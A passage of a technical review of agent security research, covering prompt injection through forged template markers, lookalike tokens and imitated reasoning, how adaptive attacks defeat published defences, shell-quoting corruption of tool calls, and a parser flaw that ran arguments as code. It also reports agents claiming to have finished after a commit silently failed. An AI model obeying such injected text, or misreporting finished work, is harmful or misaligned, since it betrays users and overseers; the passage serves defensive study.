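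Encoding forged template markers as ordinary tokens is far from a complete defence, though. Llama-3.1 still followed the attacker's instructions in about 40% of the direct-harm cases. Against Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the forged template in ordinary tokens succeeded less often than the same instruction with no markers, so an attacker would do better to drop the template.

Qwen3-8B relies much more on the text of the markers than the other families do. When the markers were already ordinary tokens, capitalising each marker's first letter lowered attack success by 39 points, compared with less than 10 on the other families. Reasoning also seems to help the attacker. With reasoning turned off, success with ordinary markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap grew to about 50 points. Apparently the model can infer from the text that a new message has begun, and then acts on that inference.

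Zhan and colleagues tested what gives a reserved token its effect on the model by changing its vector, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token it reads. On Llama-3.1, they replaced each marker's vector with that of the most similar ordinary token, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time when they used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. The effect therefore comes from a region of the model's input space that also contains some ordinary tokens, and an attacker can look for those tokens.

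They suggest that models learn this in post-training, where reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries. Comparisons of three models support this, since all three favoured the reserved marker after instruction tuning and none did before.

The effect is smaller when an attack has to succeed over a complete task. On AgentDojo, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. With Llama-3.1 on the banking tasks, ordinary encoding lowered attack success from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the agent still completed about as many of the user's tasks as before.

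### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had made nearly the same comparison and concluded the opposite, that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on particular tokens. When they split Qwen3-8B's markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%.

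Zhan and colleagues applied the same split to their own cases, and successful attacks fell by 54 points. The probability of the attacker's call hardly changed, from 99.998% to 99.860%, but on Llama-3.1 it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. They attribute the earlier result to a ceiling effect, because a measure that starts above 99% in every case can barely show a difference.

The two measures also test different things. Zhan and colleagues computed the probability by starting a tool call for the model and checking which tool's name came next. A model that would not have called any tool could therefore still score close to 100%, which probably explains why the probability can stay so high when the attack fails.

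The reconciliation is convincing but not conclusive. Deng and colleagues describe their measure only as the probability of generating the target call, so the reconstruction may not match it exactly, and they used a different forged template. They were partly right about Qwen3-8B, where the visible text accounts for most of the attack's effect as long as the model reasons first, but they were wrong to generalise from that model.

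### What the usual tokenizer setting leaves out

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option, split_special_tokens, that encodes the spelling of a reserved token as ordinary text. It applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares "special". Many configurations don't give that label to the tokens that surround tool calls and tool results, although each is still a single token in the vocabulary.

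Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 tokenizer configurations between them. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option left tool-protocol tokens intact. The affected models include Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but not Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss.

A forged block made only of these tokens can make it look as if one tool result has ended and another has begun. Reserved encoding raised this attack's success by 9.4 to 19.9 points. The attack is 18 to 51 points weaker than forging a system message, depending on the model, but it uses the same channel through which agents read the web. A developer who turns the option on gets no error and could easily believe that it covers everything.

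Zhan and colleagues' own encoder processes trusted and untrusted text separately. For untrusted text, it uses a copy of the tokenizer without the step that recognises reserved markers. The encoder left all 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo unchanged. However, the server has to identify which parts of the prompt are untrusted, which is easy for tool results but harder once a scaffold has pasted a web page into a user message.

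The encoder performed poorly when the attacker adapted. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 alternative spellings per model, used separate cases to choose the best one, and then tested it.

| Model | No defence | Encoder, six preset misspellings | Encoder, searched spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
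| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the most effective spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to the marker's, as expected from the vector experiment. Finding such tokens directly requires the model's weights, which are public for these models. An attacker targeting a closed model would have to search by trial and error.

### Models also judge by style

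Even perfect control of the markers might not stop outside text from passing as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. To measure this, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it on identical web text placed inside different role markers, so it could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

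They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside genuine tool markers. Across four open models, the probe still assigned the text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user. They also tested 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, using many framings of the same instruction. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group the probe rated least user-like and 70% of the time in the group it rated most user-like.

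Text that imitates a model's private reasoning is even more effective. Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary injection almost never worked on most of the agents they tested, but adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. In chat tests, success fell from 61% to 10% when they reworded the same argument so that it no longer sounded like the model.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually has that role. That seems too strong, because Zhan and colleagues cut success by up to 66 points without changing any words. More likely, models combine several cues and weight them differently.

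Edelman and colleagues tested this on newer models by asking them who had sent a piece of text. The text either had a misleading style but no fake markers, or was random internet text with fake markers around it. Misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by style.

An attacker can use both. Edelman and colleagues put forged user messages into tool results on AgentDojo's workspace tasks and compared each model's behavior with what it did when the real user made the same malicious request.

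| Model | Real user asks | Forged message asks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Opus 5 refused most of these requests, but it refused them about as often when they came from the user as when they were forged, so it was responding to the content of the request and not to the sender. When the tasks were harmless, forged messages succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time. The forgeries used lookalike text, so blocking outsiders from using real reserved tokens did not prevent them. The tools in these tests passed on the attacker's text without escaping it, so a deployed agent may be better protected.

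### How the defences fare when attackers adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most. For most of the twelve, the original papers had reported rates near zero.

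**Escaping.** In Deng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, replacing the angle brackets in a forged template with their HTML codes lowered the probability of the attacker's call from 100% to 46.3%. Deleting the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. This measure tends to hide effects, so a drop that large is probably real. But when Deng and colleagues used an automated search for templates, a filter that strips tags from tool results only reduced the search's success on Qwen-Flash from 55.8% to 50.0%, because the search had found variants that the filter didn't recognise. Escaping is much more reliable against copied commands, because a parser that requires an exact tag ignores slightly different ones, whereas a model may accept them.

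**Marking.** In a method called Spotlighting, a scaffold puts delimiters around part of the prompt and tells the model how to treat that part. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, attacks from a fixed list beat this defence as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. People in a red-teaming competition found another 265 successful attacks. Random delimiters would stop a page from closing the marked block early, but an attack can work without closing it. One successful attack, on a related defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task, without pretending to be a new message.

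**Training models to prioritise instructions.** Developers can train a model to follow the system and user messages over anything in a tool result. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defences, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which both train models on examples of injections. Results from Edelman and colleagues suggest that such training might not generalise to other kinds of attack. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, and separately to resist fake markers. Each version did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. Training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading style. Training on style helped slightly against a few fake markers, but not at all against markers in Qwen's own format. Developers could train on both kinds of attack, but an attacker could then look for a third.

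**Separate embeddings.** The serving stack can mark the role of each message inside the model by adding a signal to every token's vector. Text from a web page can't contain this signal, which is present throughout the message instead of only at its boundaries. Edelman and colleagues note that papers on such designs report more resistance to prompt injection but include no tests of forged special tokens. That gap is unfortunate because the designs seem best suited to stopping this attack. The model would still have to learn to give the signal priority over the style of the text, and developers can't add the signal to a model they can only reach through an API.

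**Images.** *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) turns every tool result into an image of its text, so it needs no delimiters or escaping. Models can read the image but are less likely to follow instructions in it, presumably because they learned to follow instructions mainly as text. On AgentDojo, the worst-case success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

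Those are the best results against adaptive attackers among these defences, but the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that both models solved fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, because exact characters matter there. Zhang and colleagues also found that harmless training on instructions in images weakens the effect, so future models may lose it. A model that transcribes a picture can still copy a command tag into its output, so the scaffold's parser needs its own protection.

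The server always has a record of which message each piece of text came from, so Edelman and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a model treats part of a tool result as something else. They trained it on fake conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks, and it separated clean from forged text almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote the text also worked, except when the forged text included an instruction to lie about it. On Gemma 4 31B, that instruction hid nearly every attack from this check.

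The probe also caught those attacks, and it adds little computation. It's less certain how well it would work against text optimised to evade it. It also can't catch an injection that the model correctly identifies as part of a web page but follows anyway, which is one reason to keep authority outside the text, as CaMeL does.

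## Does the action that runs match the call the model wrote?

Even without an attacker, the action that runs may differ from the call the model wrote, although the call was correct and the parser recognised it. The risk is greatest for tools that run shell commands, because after the scaffold extracts the command, a shell, the operating system and the target program may each parse it again, with different rules for quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks.

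### One command, five readings

Suppose a model on a Windows computer wants to run a one-line Python program and writes this for PowerShell, a Windows shell:

```
python -c 'print("Oslo")'
```

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* divides the path from model to program into five steps, which it calls hops. In Windows PowerShell 5.1, the quotation marks around "Oslo" disappear at the fourth:

1. Tool serialization: the call arrives as JSON, with a backslash before each double quotation mark. The scaffold decodes it and gets the original command back.
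2. Host wrapper: the scaffold starts PowerShell and passes it the command as a single argument. Nothing changes.
3. Shell parse: PowerShell removes the single quotation marks and correctly works out that Python should receive `print("Oslo")`.
4. Process interface: Windows gives a new program one line of text instead of a list of arguments. PowerShell writes `python -c print("Oslo")` without protecting the inner quotation marks. Python's start-up code splits the line into arguments, treats the marks as grouping symbols and drops them.
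5. Target parser: Python reads `print(Oslo)`, looks for a variable called Oslo and reports that there isn't one.

The model now gets an error about a variable it never used. Some scaffolds instead append the command to PowerShell's own command line, and then the marks disappear at the second hop. On Linux, a program can start another with a list of separate arguments, so the fourth hop has no command line to split.

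Sometimes a command changes before it runs and no error appears. The researchers asked 13 models to save a change in Git, a version-control system, with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but launching it through PowerShell altered it. Only one of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 of the failed runs, the model claimed to have finished.

### One extra shell

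Commands for a remote machine or a container often pass through an additional shell. Suppose a model wants to save a price and writes:

```
printf '%s' 'costs $5' > note.txt
```

The single quotation marks tell Bash, the usual Linux shell, to leave the dollar sign alone. If the scaffold puts this command inside another one, it becomes:

```
bash -c "printf '%s' 'costs $5' > note.txt"
```

Single quotation marks are ordinary characters inside double ones, so the outer shell treats `$5` as a variable and replaces it with its empty value. The file contains only "costs", and the command reports success.

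Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from such a layer in *QuoteBench*. They had eight model configurations write Bash commands for 56 small tasks, then ran each command directly and again, unchanged, through an extra shell, so only that shell could explain a difference. They checked the resulting files and data because 23% to 47% of the failing runs returned a success exit code.

The extra shell lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Of 415 commands that worked when run directly, 292 failed when run through the extra shell. A real connection through SSH, the standard program for running remote commands, had almost exactly the same effect.

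They also told the models about the extra shell in one sentence that included no advice on quoting. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed.

| | Run directly | Run through the extra shell |
|---|---|---|
| Model not told about the extra shell | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Model told about the extra shell | 55.4% | 91.1% |

The extra shell breaks most ordinary commands, and the model compensates by writing different ones, which often fail without the shell. A benchmark that compared only 94.6% with 91.1% would miss this, and the shell would seem hardly to matter. Six of the eight configurations adapted their commands to some degree, but Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not.

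The scaffold can solve the problem by escaping each command before inserting it, without any change to the model's output. When Li and colleagues did this, all 448 commands had the same outcome as when run directly. In the main test they deliberately left the text unescaped, so their results show how much damage this mistake does but not how often it occurs in scaffolds.

### What happened to 47,828 recorded commands

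*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* measures how often real commands change before they run. Its main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made on Windows over 11 weeks, in 261 sessions by six developers at one company.

Running a recorded command again could delete files or send a message twice, so the researchers kept each scaffold's way of starting the shell but replaced whatever would have run the command with a "witness", which only records what it receives. For Bash, they set BASH_ENV to name a file that Bash runs before the command. This file reported the command's text and stopped Bash before the command ran. For programs started from PowerShell, a small probe took the program's place and recorded the arguments it received.

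The researchers then used the receiver's own parser to compare what each hop received with what the model sent, because different texts can mean the same thing. In Bash, for example, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word. A plain text comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 pairs that people had labelled as equivalent. To test the method, the researchers introduced faults at known hops. The method found the right hop in all 30 cases where the fault changed what the program received.

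The analysis focuses on 11,982 calls whose text put them at risk. For Bash, these were calls with a pair of backslashes, at least 1,000 characters, or a heredoc (a block of text written directly into a command). For PowerShell, they were calls that passed a program an empty argument or one containing a double quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

| Scaffold and shell | Calls at risk | Calls changed | Share |
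|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |

Only 1,199 of the 47,828 calls (2.5%) changed. But agents make many calls per session, and at least one call changed in 65 of the 199 sessions that had any call at risk.

The Bash problem comes from Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows. As a command enters it, Git Bash can merge pairs of backslashes and cut an argument off after about 8,000 characters. Suppose a model uses a heredoc to save a Python file with this line:

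```
folder = "C:\\new"
```

The file may end up with:

```
folder = "C:\new"
```

Python reads `\n` as a line break, so the program now looks for a folder that doesn't exist. The save worked, so no error prompts the model to check the file. Of 663 Bash calls that ran with altered backslashes, 535 (80.7%) returned no error. Some of these will have been harmless, since a missing backslash in a comment doesn't matter. Cut commands are easier to notice, and all 11 that the replay identified had returned an error when they first ran.

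The replay probably misses many commands that were cut off. Claude Code adds its own text around each command, which counts toward the length limit, and the researchers replayed every call with the shortest version of that text. Among the parse errors in the original sessions, they found 231 valid commands that had been damaged only because the added text was longer.

Of the 306 parse errors that came from the path, the agent got past 162 by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and never retried the other 114. Each call that succeeded after retrying used 3.9 times as many tokens as a request without errors.

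### How far the Windows figures extend

Two developers from outside the company provided additional sessions. On Windows, 7 of their 657 at-risk calls changed, about 1%, compared with 10% in the main sample. All seven changes were silent, so the problem also occurs outside the company, but its frequency seems to depend heavily on what people are working on. The 12.0% figure is best read as the rate for one team's work with Claude Code on Windows.

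On Linux, scaffolds usually pass the command to Bash as a single argument. This method changed none of the commands in 1,779 calls by four scaffolds, 4,012 calls by nine developers and 161,214 calls from the outside sessions.

Linux scaffolds that handle commands in other ways do change some of them. Terminus-2, a scaffold common on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, types commands into an interactive Bash window, where a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. Public runs by Terminus-2 and a related scaffold contained 245 batches of keystrokes with one of these characters in a risky position, and 186 of those batches changed. The changes affected 137 of 4,356 scored runs, about 3%, which could matter when two models have nearly equal scores.

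All ten scaffolds in the study changed at least one test command on some platform. The weakness is therefore widespread, but the study deliberately used commands with awkward characters, so this result is weak evidence of how often users encounter it.

### Why transcripts blame the model

A transcript records the command the model sent and the result it got back, but not what the shell received. A reader who sees an error about quotation marks after a long command will therefore suspect the model. The same happens when a call is lost before the scaffold sees it.

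To test this, two people labelled failed calls from the main sample by whether the error came from the model, the path or another program inside the command. Of the 102 failures with reference labels, 56 were labelled as path errors. The researchers gave the same failures to Who&When, a published method in which a language model reads the transcript and decides what went wrong. The simplest version attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the model that wrote the call and identified none of the 56 path errors.

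Two other versions of the judge attributed failures to the path more often, but with little accuracy. The version that read the transcript step by step identified 29 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to the path. The witness method identified 54 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

The 95.1% figure comes from a single judge, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B. A newer model might recognise the symptoms of a known Windows problem, but it would still be guessing, because the transcript doesn't contain the text that arrived. The sample also deliberately includes each kind of failure, so its proportions don't give the overall share of failures that the path caused.

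### Repairing the path

The researchers' repair, INTACT, delivers the command in a form that the faulty hop can't alter. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command to a file that Bash then reads, which avoids the length limit and the merging of backslashes. At PowerShell's fourth hop, it adds the missing escapes, so Python's start-up code receives `print(\"Oslo\")` and turns it back into `print("Oslo")`. When the second hop also removes quotation marks, INTACT encodes the whole script in characters that need no quoting.

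If a call has no safe form, INTACT rejects it and reports to the model what didn't run. The old Windows shell cmd.exe, for example, stops reading a command at the first line break, so INTACT rejects multi-line commands there. Without INTACT, 30 of 31 such commands in one scaffold ran as an empty program.

The 79.2% recovery rate comes from a benchmark built on the kinds of changes the researchers had observed. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one piece of text, which triggers a change only in the risky version. The researchers took 173 pairs in which a model had passed the harmless version and failed the risky one after a call changed. They replayed the model's recorded actions with the path repaired, and 137 passed. As a check, they did the same for 187 failures with no changed call, and none passed.

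Repairing the path could not have prevented most of the 36 remaining failures. In 22, a later action failed although nothing had changed it, and in 12, the model had already given up after a misleading error. In the other two, INTACT couldn't handle the command.

When two hops each damage a command, fixing only one may appear to achieve little. In the PowerShell launch that damages quotation marks at both the second and fourth hops, repairing only the fourth recovered none of the 69 failures, repairing only the second recovered 31, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who tried repairing the fourth hop first could easily conclude that it wasn't the problem.

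INTACT also helped when models attempted the tasks from scratch. On that launch, three models together passed 127 of 201 tasks with INTACT and 26 without it. With Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT raised the total from 109 to 125. An ordinary temporary file also raised it to 125, because INTACT uses a file there too, so a developer who has only that problem doesn't need the full system.

Explaining the problem to the model worked badly in these tests. The two Qwen2.5 models did no better on the longer tasks when the tool result showed the command both as sent and as received. Describing the path made one of them worse, because the model started joining commands with a symbol that PowerShell 5.1 rejects. The newer models in QuoteBench adapted much better, so the Qwen models' age may partly explain these results. Repairing the scaffold is still safer because it doesn't depend on the model's ability.

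In the company's own sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, including 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added about 4 milliseconds to each. None of the rerouted calls that ran had changed. These results come from the tool's developers, who have also put it into a commercial product, and nobody else seems to have repeated them yet. In QuoteBench, running commands from a temporary script also undid all the damage from the extra shell, which independently supports the part of INTACT that uses a file.

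### When the parser runs an argument as code

The parser can turn an argument into an unintended action. Qwen3-Coder writes its arguments as text between tags, so vLLM's parser for the model has to determine whether `5` is a number or text. For some values, the parser used eval(), a Python function that runs text as code. This turns the text `[1, 2]` into a list, but it would also run an expression that deletes files.

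GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and lists every version from 0.10.0 up to the fix in 0.10.1.1 as affected. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), three conditions had to hold: the operator had enabled tool calling, the operator had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool's schema left the argument's type undefined or gave one that the parser didn't recognise. GitHub's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) describes the attacker as a logged-in user who gets the model to pass code as an argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "Important" instead of critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials.

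That requirement may be less reassuring for an agent that reads the web, since a page could in principle lead the model to copy the page's text into an argument even when the user is innocent. The code would run on the model's server before the scaffold received the call, so the scaffold's permission checks would come too late to stop it.

Copies of a parser don't receive its fixes automatically. *qwen3coder tool parser* is a third party's copy on Hugging Face that still uses eval(). Another copy on Hugging Face, *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, uses the safer literal_eval(), which accepts plain values such as numbers and lists but doesn't run code.

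The safer copy still substitutes a value when it should report an error. If an argument should be true or false and the model writes something else, the parser logs a warning and returns false. Suppose a tool for deleting old files has a "dry_run" setting, which makes it list the files without deleting them. If the model writes "yes" instead of "true", the parser returns false and the tool deletes the files. False is valid under the schema, so a later type check wouldn't catch the mistake.

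### Call fragments as file names

Wu Long, in *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*, describes what happened when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, failed to reject malformed calls. A user had asked it to search the web with Kimi K2.5 and later found files and folders with names like these:

```
. "path": "
.functions.write:8  \n{"path": "
```

According to Wu Long, the model wrote broken calls, and the parser couldn't assemble them because it was reading them piece by piece as they arrived. Some pieces still reached the file-writing tool, which used them as file paths.

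The names support part of this account. "functions.write:8" has the form of Kimi's call identifiers, which belong in the markup around a call and not in its arguments, so something must have split the text in the wrong place. It's less clear what did, because the request had passed through two intermediary services, and either could have damaged the call before OpenClaw parsed it.

Trilogy AI's *Taming Tool Calling with Kimi K2.5* reports a similar case, in which a file path contained an entire command for drafting an email. It attributes the error to the model's tendency to confuse tools when it has more than 20 to choose from. If so, the call may have been well formed, and only a check on the path would have caught the error.

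Wu Long recommends rejecting any path that contains line breaks, braces or quotation marks. That would have stopped these files, but it would also reject some unusual but legitimate names. The more general fix is a parser that returns either a complete, valid call or an error.

### Parse once

These failures suggest a simple rule for scaffolds: parse the call once, reject it if it doesn't parse, and pass on the parsed object instead of its text. Suppose the search tool is a separate program. A scaffold could start it in either of these ways:

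```
run("search \"" + query + "\"")
run(["search", query])
```

The first line builds a string that a shell then parses. It works for a query about the weather in Oslo but fails if the query contains quotation marks. The second line keeps the program's name and the query as separate values, much as a parameterised database query does. On Windows, the code that starts the program still has to join these values into a single command line, but a well-tested library can do the escaping.

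The rule also applies to JSON. When Li and colleagues inserted their stored commands into JSON by just putting quotation marks around them, success fell by 51.8 to 66.1 points. It did not fall when they used a JSON library instead.

Components that share a format can still parse it differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that 558 of 4,693 deployed tool schemas gave different arguments or verdicts across components. If the permission check and the tool use the same parsed object, the check examines exactly the values that the tool will use.

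A shell command can't follow the rule completely, because it is a small program that a shell has to parse. The scaffold can still make sure that only one shell parses it, for example by putting the command in a file. For common operations such as saving a file, a dedicated tool with separate fields for the path and the content avoids the shell.

Rejecting calls has a drawback too. Ronacher saw Claude add invented fields to otherwise correct edits, and it had to redo those edits because the calls were rejected. Dropping the unknown fields would have been harmless there, but it could be dangerous if a field was meant to limit what the tool did.

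Separate fields don't prevent every mistake either. In a small trial by Li and colleagues, 11 of 36 programs made of structured operations still failed, mostly because the model had copied the markers around a piece of text along with the text. The receiving system can also reinterpret a value that arrived intact. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* describes a test in which a file server on Windows was asked to save a file called `a:b`. The server stored the contents as hidden data attached to a file called `a` and reported success. A scaffold could catch this error by listing the folder after the save.
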